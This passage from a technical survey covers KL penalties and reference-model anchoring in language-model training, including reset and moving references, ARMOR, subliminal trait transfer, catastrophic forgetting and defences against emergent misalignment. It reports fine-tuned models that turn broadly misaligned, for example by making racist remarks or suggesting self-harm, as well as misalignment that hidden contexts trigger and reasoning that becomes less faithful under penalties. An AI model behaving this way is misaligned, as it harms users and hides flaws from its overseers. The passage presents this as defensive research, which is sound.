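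| reference reset periodically | drift since the last reset | none |
| moving average of the weights | fast change | none |
| best checkpoint so far | departure from the best known policy | none, if later checkpoints replace it |
| policy that generated the data | large changes in one round | none |
| starting model and current policy together | both total drift and fast change | a limit, but a looser one than β suggests |

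Suppose that training reaches the KL optimum, makes the result its new reference, and starts again. Each round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so after n rounds

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β )

This is exactly the optimum for a penalty of strength β/n towards the original reference. The next table shows the result for the three-answer question with β = 2.

| Round | Share of C | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
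|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 57% | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.33 | 6.2 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.63 nats, but after four rounds an answer that the original policy gave once in a thousand times has become the most common. A developer who tracks only the KL to the current reference would miss this.

Once a policy has settled close to a fixed reference, it stops improving. Resetting the reference can let it improve again. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia method for long training runs, resets its reference periodically for this reason.

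A moving average updates the reference a little at every step. Zhang and Ba use

θ_ema ← η · θ_ema + (1 − η) · θ

where θ is the current weights and η is slightly below 1. For a single weight with a steady reward slope g, step size α and Fisher information F, their equations imply that the gap between the weight and its average settles at

gap = αg/(1 − η + αβF)

The weight keeps moving by (1 − η) times the gap at every step. If αg = 0.001, η = 0.99 and αβF = 0.04, the gap settles at 0.02 and the weight moves 0.0002 per step, a fifth of its speed without a penalty. After 10,000 steps the weight has moved about 2 units, but the penalty still reflects a gap of only 0.02. With a fixed reference, the same penalty would have stopped the weight 0.025 from the reference.

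Zhang and Ba also show that too strong a penalty makes the gap unstable. If αβF exceeds 1 + η for any direction in the weights, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Below that limit, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their complete method reached 53.9% accuracy on olympiad mathematics, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. That gain reflects the combined effect of the moving average and their better KL estimate. In the search-engine experiment described earlier, switching from a fixed reference to a moving one while keeping the same estimator accounted for 3.6 points of an 11-point gain.

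Holding a model close to a recent policy can still slow its drift from the starting model, as PPO's restraint on each update did in experiments by Gao and colleagues. That restraint seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model, and they don't know why.

### Anchoring to the best checkpoint

Training can go wrong even when the reward is accurate. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with DAPO. Its accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but accuracy on new competition problems peaked and then fell. A program checked the answers in both cases, so the model was not exploiting a flawed reward model. Huang and colleagues believe it had learned patterns that worked on the training problems but didn't generalise.

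They went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and resumed training with different values of β:

- With no penalty, accuracy on new problems began to fall at once.
- With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell.
- With β = 1.0, it stayed stable but stopped improving.

Using the original model as the reference was worse, and performance deteriorated rapidly.

Like Li, Zhou and colleagues, Huang and colleagues blame reverse KL for the lost solutions. Their measurements fit this, since a larger β reduced reverse KL much more than forward KL. But their main runs put the k3 estimator in the loss, which in effect penalises forward KL. Runs with k2, which penalises reverse KL, failed in the same way, so the direction of the KL is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both estimators use the policy's own samples, so neither can restore a solution that the policy no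 longer produces.

Their method, ARMOR, avoids that problem by sampling from the reference. Each group of answers includes one correct answer that the best checkpoint wrote. ARMOR also replaces the policy in PPO's clipping ratio with a mixture of the policy and the reference, which widens the clipping band for tokens that are likely under the reference. Suppose a token's probability is 10% under the reference but has fallen to 0.1% under the policy. Ordinary clipping with DAPO's upper limit stops rewarding increases in one round once the probability reaches 0.128%, whereas a mixture that is 6.25% reference raises that limit to 0.315%.

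The table shows the average accuracy on three competition mathematics tests and the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Each "before" score comes from the best checkpoint of ordinary training.

| Model and first-stage method | Maths before | Maths after ARMOR | GPQA before | GPQA after ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, DAPO | 40.6% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, DAPO | 45.6% | 54.3% | 49.9% | 56.3% |
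| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, QAE | 43.1% | 44.8% | 40.8% | 39.0% |

QAE scores answers relative to their group in a different way, and it sometimes discards the reference's answer. Huang and colleagues also used one of the three mathematics tests to choose the checkpoints, which may have inflated the averages. On AIME 2025, which they did not use for that choice, the gains were 2.9, 6.4 and 0.2 points. Sampling from the reference added about 25% overhead to generating answers.

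ARMOR worked better when it replaced the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps than when it kept the same one throughout. On the Qwen3 model, replacing the reference at every step gave fast early gains, but training later became unstable. Replacing it at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing it kept the early gains and avoided the instability. The quality of the reference also mattered, because training that started from an already deteriorated checkpoint still led to improvement but reached a lower peak.

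### Two references at once

The two-penalty blend that He and colleagues tested, mentioned in the first section, pulls towards the starting model π_0 and the current policy π_t:

β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

Here α is the share of the penalty that goes to the starting model, π_0, and the rest goes to the current policy, π_t. The paper proves that the two penalties together are equivalent to a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). If the starting model flatters 10% of the time and the current policy 50%, an equal blend flatters 25% of the time. With α = 0.1, a value the paper often uses, the blend flatters 45% of the time.

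Unlike a purely moving reference, the blend eventually stops the policy from drifting. The policy stops changing when a further round gives the same policy back. For a fixed reward, solving that condition gives

π(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/(αβ) )

The lasting strength of the penalty toward the starting model is therefore αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it is 0.005, and with α = 0 nothing holds the policy near the starting model. He and colleagues rescale the rewards in each batch, so the exact strength varies. When they set α to 0, the model wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them did not end properly. Lower values of α raised measured performance but also made answers longer, so some of the gain may reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers.

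The full method turns the two penalties into a weighted form of imitation training. Averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 92.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. With a newer model and judge, the method scored 82.6% and the best alternative 76.7%. The second reference doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a version that combined the same two penalties with ordinary reinforcement learning was unstable and its reward collapsed.

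### Early penalties and late ones

In *subliminal learning*, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model and acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the text never mentions that trait. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a KL penalty could block the trait and still let the student learn the task.

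They told each teacher to love a particular animal and had it write solutions to school math problems. They removed solutions that mentioned the animal or got the answer wrong, then trained a student on the rest for three epochs (passes through the data). The teacher and student started as the same model. To measure the trait, they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and calculated the probability that its answer began with the teacher's animal.

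The penalty was the forward KL from the original model. Its strength was 1 throughout the first epoch and then fell steadily to zero by the end of the third. The table gives the average gains over the original model, in percentage points.

| Model | Trait, no penalty | Trait, early penalty | Maths, no penalty | Maths, early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
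| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| average | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The penalty cut the average trait gain by about three quarters and lowered the average maths gain by only 0.8 points, though it lowered Llama's maths gain by 7.3 points. Most of the trait gain came from Gemma. The other four models had an average trait gain of 0.82 points without the penalty and 0.03 with it. When the teachers wrote number sequences instead of maths solutions, the average trait gain fell from 3.0 points to 0.2.

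A second experiment compared schedules using a more visible habit, answering in French. A teacher solved the problems in French, and Yanagisawa and colleagues then asked the student questions in English. The original student appeared to answer in French 5.5% of the time, partly because the language detector made errors, and solved 29.3% of the maths problems.

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
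|---|---|---|
| never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| first epoch, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| final epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch kept nearly all the gain in maths and almost eliminated answers in French. Applying the same penalty in the final epoch instead did worse on both. The French figures are averages over the whole of training, so they include answers from before the late penalty began and make it look less effective than it was. The early penalty still scored 14 points higher in maths.

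Without a penalty, the student was answering in French more than 90% of the time within 100 steps, so a late penalty has to undo an existing habit. It also pulls the student back towards the original model's weaker maths. An early penalty leaves the later epochs free for learning the task. These differences don't explain why French stayed rare after the early penalty ended, and Yanagisawa and colleagues have not identified the mechanism. Stopping training early didn't prevent the animal traits, so in that case the penalty did more than shorten training.

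The best schedule for these students is nearly the reverse of ARMOR's best schedule for Qwen3, which let the reference follow the policy at first and fixed it later. The difference fits the timing of the two problems, since the students picked up French almost immediately, while DAPO's accuracy on new problems declined only after improving for a long time. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably transfer misaligned behaviour, so their evidence for early penalties covers only animal preferences and the language of the answer.

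Developers can also vary the penalty's weight from token to token. The UK AI Security Institute found that applying a penalty to a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a less faithful account of the model's behaviour.

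## Does anchoring preserve safe behaviour and old skills during fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on chemistry questions may make it worse at writing code or at refusing dangerous requests, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Models that end up closer to their starting point generally forget less. An explicit penalty is only one way to keep them close, and its effect depends on which inputs it covers.

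### Forgetting and the KL on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested each one on the new task and on old skills such as general knowledge, coding and following instructions.

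The old skills barely changed as reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, but they declined with SFT. The decline was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses in the old skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting in a network small enough to train to completion many times. The network first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. In this second stage, any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "2" and "8" were acceptable labels for a picture of a 4. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several distances between the network before and after the second stage.

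| Distance from the original network | Variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| total variation on the new task | 80% |
| weights, Fisher-weighted squared distance | 58% |
| activations, squared distance | 55% |
| weights, sum of absolute changes | 34% |

When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, results from SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy measurements. They measured KL only on inputs from the new task, so developers can track it without data on the old skills.

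Two further tests suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the training method. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels that would move the network least in KL. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers written by a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

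### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

Suppose the network is given a picture of a 4 and assigns a probability of 50% to "4", 20% to "2", 10% to "8", and 20% in total to the odd digits. Dropping the odd digits and rescaling the rest gives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The network is now always right, and its reverse KL from the original distribution is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. SFT on examples that label every such picture "8" also makes it always right, but the reverse KL is then ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

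In general, if a model succeeds with probability p, the closest policy that always succeeds has a reverse KL of ln(1/p) from that model. Reinforcement learning moves towards this policy because it samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps converges to the policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model, among the always-successful policies that the model can represent.

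The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex set of representable policies, meaning that any blend of two such policies is also in the set. Real networks don't meet the convexity condition, and real training usually stops before it converges. Even the nearest solution can be far from the starting model if that model rarely succeeds.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own outputs, known as *on-policy* training, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, and it forgot as little as with GRPO. A model that learned from both right and wrong answers written by other models forgot about as much as with SFT. The benefit therefore comes from on-policy training.

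They don't explain why a larger KL on a new task should damage unrelated skills, and they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

### Replications and challenges

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its tests of old skills included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.05 made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused substantial forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced that forgetting.

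Their explanation is that SFT minimises the forward KL to the ideal policy, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL. They illustrate this with a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Learning the new task with forward KL reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 12 percentage points, while reverse KL left it almost intact. However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the forward version fitted only new-task data, while the reverse version fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. The illustration therefore changes the target as well as the direction of the KL.

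*GFT* (2026) found the same ranking in a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where SFT produced the largest KL and the most forgetting.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute how much SFT has to forget. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they showed that the learning rate and batch size strongly affect forgetting. On a tool-use task, gentler settings lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on the new task by only 1 point and preserved 9 more points on old skills. They also reran the case where Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most, and found SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of old skills.

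Most of their comparisons are with *self-distillation*, an on-policy method in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that is given the example solution. The table shows changes in percentage points, with settings they chose for both learning and retention.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss of old skills | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss of old skills |
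|---|---|---|---|---|
| chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

So on-policy training isn't necessary for retaining old skills, though it helped on the bar exam and worked over a wider range of learning rates. These results don't contradict the link between KL and forgetting, because a lower learning rate normally moves a model less. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and found no difference that would have warned them of severe forgetting. Weight distances also predicted forgetting poorly in the digit test.

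The source of the example answers matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers written by a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably closer to the examples. On a graduate-level science test outside its training, the smaller Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

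Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more old skills than one trained with SFT, despite a larger KL from the original model. This seems to contradict the KL account, but the experiment is not a direct test of it. They measured KL on the old tasks, whereas the relationship in *RL's Razor* concerns KL on the new task. They also used a single 3-billion-parameter model and started the reinforcement learning from the SFT model.

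### Old tasks outside the penalty

Models trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a great deal over a series of tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026) trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 4 billion parameters. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

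| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The KL penalty reduced the decline from 10.9 points to 6.5 on this model, but it did not help consistently across the three model sizes they tested. Luo and colleagues blame the inputs, since GRPO computes the penalty only on prompts from the current task. What limits forgetting is the KL on the old task's prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and K is the forward KL for whole answers to those prompts, they prove that

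fall in the old task's average reward ≤ √(K/2)

A K of 0.02 nats limits the fall to 0.1, while a K of 2 nats allows any fall. A penalty on the new task doesn't directly limit K.

This is compatible with *RL's Razor*, where nothing penalised the KL. A distance can predict forgetting when training is free to change it, but reducing that distance on the new task may still leave the old tasks unprotected. (Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting GRPO's KL term for the lower forgetting, but those runs had no such term.)

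CPO anchors weights and needs no old data. After each task it marks the weights that moved most, and during later tasks it penalises the absolute size of any change to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%. Marking the weights that moved most but penalising the squared change gave 57.4%, perhaps because a squared penalty allows many small changes, though the two penalties may also have differed in effective strength.

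### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can also make it behave badly in general, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Kaczér and colleagues credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. Those models later made racist and sexist remarks or suggested self-harm when asked about things unrelated to code.

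Kaczér and colleagues tested defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. One of their four datasets contained code with hidden flaws, and the other three contained subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. In each run, they trained a Qwen2.5 model on 5,400 examples from one dataset. The model then answered 24 open-ended questions on other subjects, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

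They compared five kinds of intervention:

- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 keeps outputs close to the original model on the fine-tuning data.
- LDIFS, the squared activation penalty from the earlier section, applies to the same data.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. The direction is the average difference between activations when a prompt asks for evil answers and when it asks for helpful ones. With the direction already present, the weights have less need to change to produce harmful answers, and developers remove it after training.
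- Inoculation prompting puts "You are an evil, malicious assistant" in the system prompt during training, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with that instruction.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary helpful answers, in this case 5% extra data.

For interleaving, they also tried choosing the data. Their best version scores each candidate answer by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model

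The loss is the average negative log-probability per token. If it is 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, the score is 0.5. Misaligned models are much less likely than the aligned model to write high-scoring answers. The misaligned models were fine-tuned on the other three datasets, so the selection didn't require the customer's data. Kaczér and colleagues also removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

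The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first four columns give the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets. The fifth gives the percentage of misaligned answers to questions on the trained subject, which shows whether the model still learned its narrow task, and the sixth gives the percentage of incoherent answers to the general questions.

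| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Narrow task learned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| no defence | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
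| random mixed-in data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| chosen mixed-in data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| original model's own answers mixed in | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 36.6 | 14.5 |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by more than 90% and left the model more coherent than the other methods did, but it roughly halved learning of the narrow task. Mixing selected data into the training set suppressed broad misalignment slightly better and preserved learning of the narrow task, which is why Kaczér and colleagues rate it best overall.

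That ranking depends on what developers value and on how much data they add. On a 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 0.6% with the persona vector, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with chosen data. Raising the share of added data to 50% substantially reduced the chosen-data figure. Every score in these comparisons comes from a single run.

### Wanted and unwanted change

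A company offering fine-tuning also needs its defence to let customers teach the model harmless new things. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with algebra problems that swap the meanings of the operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. They also used reading-comprehension questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three versions of the swapped problems.

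| Training | Normal algebra | Swapped algebra | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40.8% | 0–1% | 0% | 66.3% |
| no defence | 37.0% | 30–38% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 48.2% | 0–1% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| LDIFS | 36.0% | 29–38% | 39.5% | not tested |
| persona vector | 36.8% | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| inoculation prompt | 35.9% | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| mixed-in data | 37.1% | 33–38% | 40.3% | 91.3% |

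The last row uses chosen data, except in school maths, where the mixed-in data were random.

With the KL penalty, the model learned none of the swapped versions. The penalty depends only on how the new probabilities compare with the old ones, so it penalises a useful new meaning for a plus sign just as it penalises harmful medical advice, because both make an answer common that the original model rarely gave. The other successful defences include some information about what is unwanted, in the form of an evil direction, an evil prompt or examples of good behaviour.

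The penalty's strength doesn't fully explain the complete failure on swapped algebra. Suppose the original model gives the right token once in a million times. SFT with the penalty minimises −ln p + 0.1 · KL, where p is that token's new probability. If the program averages both terms over tokens, the loss is lowest when p is about 69% for reverse KL and 91% for forward KL. A fully trained model should therefore usually give the right token. But accuracy reached only 30% to 38% even without a defence, so the penalty may have slowed learning too much for a run of that length.

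The Faroese result shows that a model can still learn an unfamiliar task under the same penalty. On school mathematics, β = 0.1 lowered accuracy by only 3 points, but β = 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the untrained model. The persona vector did much more damage on mathematics, probably because reinforcement learning makes the model write its own answers while the evil direction is active.

### Where the penalty applies

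Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL only on the fine-tuning data, which didn't include the general questions, so the penalty's success on those questions was indirect. To explain emergent misalignment, they cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that becoming generally misaligned takes smaller weight changes than becoming misaligned on only one subject, and gives a more stable solution. If so, a plain penalty on weight distance could worsen emergent misalignment, because it favours the smaller change among solutions that fit the data equally well.

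In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning schedule for one dataset. No run fitted the data equally well and behaved clearly better in general.

According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads again after a little training without the KL penalty. Once the penalty is removed, training on the narrow data probably still pushes the model toward the general solution. In the earlier experiment on answering in French, the habit stayed rare after an early penalty ended. Because the results differ, developers can't assume that a temporary penalty has a lasting effect.

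Anchoring on different inputs can avoid much of the interference with learning the new task. In the last row of the 7B misalignment table, the added data are the original model's own answers to general prompts. Imitating those answers is a sampled form of forward KL, applied to general prompts instead of the customer's data. It cut broad misalignment by 90%, about as much as the KL penalty did, without reducing learning of the narrow task. The two methods also differ in strength and in the direction or estimator of the KL, so the choice of inputs may not explain the whole difference in task learning.

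Tests on a fixed set of questions can miss misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common defences, including mixed-in data and inoculation prompts, can hide emergent misalignment until such a context triggers it. When a test included the inoculation prompt, a model trained with that prompt could behave worse than one trained without it. The study did not cover KL penalties or persona vectors.

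Emergent misalignment also varies between models and datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalised, further training could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

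Stopping early may often be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved models throughout training on insecure code and found that, on average, they had learned 93% of the task before broad misalignment appeared. In 71% of the affected runs, an earlier version had at least 90% of the skill and no emergent misalignment. Finding that version requires a test for misalignment, so early stopping can also miss misalignment that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

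### Restoring behaviour after fine-tuning

Instead of restraining a model while it learns, developers can let it change and then pull it back. *On-policy distillation*, mentioned earlier as a way to merge specialist models, can do this with an earlier version of the model as the teacher. The reverse KL to the teacher is then the whole objective, so each token that the model writes earns

ln π_teacher(token) − ln π(token)

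Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) tested this on an assistant trained on a company's internal documents. Qwen3-8B started with good instruction-following and little knowledge of the company. Further training on documents alone taught it the most but badly damaged its instruction-following. Using 30% chat data written by Qwen3-8B itself prevented most of the damage. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B on general chat prompts then recovered most of the remaining loss.

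| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| original | 18% | 85% |
| trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| the same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student's score on company knowledge rose from 36% to 41%, even though the teacher had almost no knowledge of the company. Training minimised the KL divergence to the teacher on chat prompts, which mainly restored the behaviour the developers wanted. Doing the same on questions about the company would have pulled the student towards the teacher's wrong answers.

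Thinking Machines Lab found that no mixture of company documents and chat preserved the model's original score for following instructions. Training only a small adapter didn't preserve it either, and the model learned less about the company. The lab then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, and even this made it worse at following instructions.

This happens even though the data match the model exactly and the average gradient at the start is zero, because each batch is a finite sample and SFT makes whichever tokens are in it more likely. These changes cancel only on average, so the model drifts and the stored answers are no longer typical of what it writes. In on-policy distillation, the reward for every token is exactly zero when the student matches the teacher. If the student drifts, the rewards pull it back towards the fixed teacher.

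Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means the teacher would be likely to behave the same way. The teacher's predictions can still be a poor guide in strange contexts, as in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where a few empty lines made Mixtral predict more empty lines. The student would also learn any unsafe behaviour the teacher has. The company-assistant experiment measured instruction-following and knowledge, so it doesn't show whether distillation restores refusals of dangerous requests or removes emergent misalignment.
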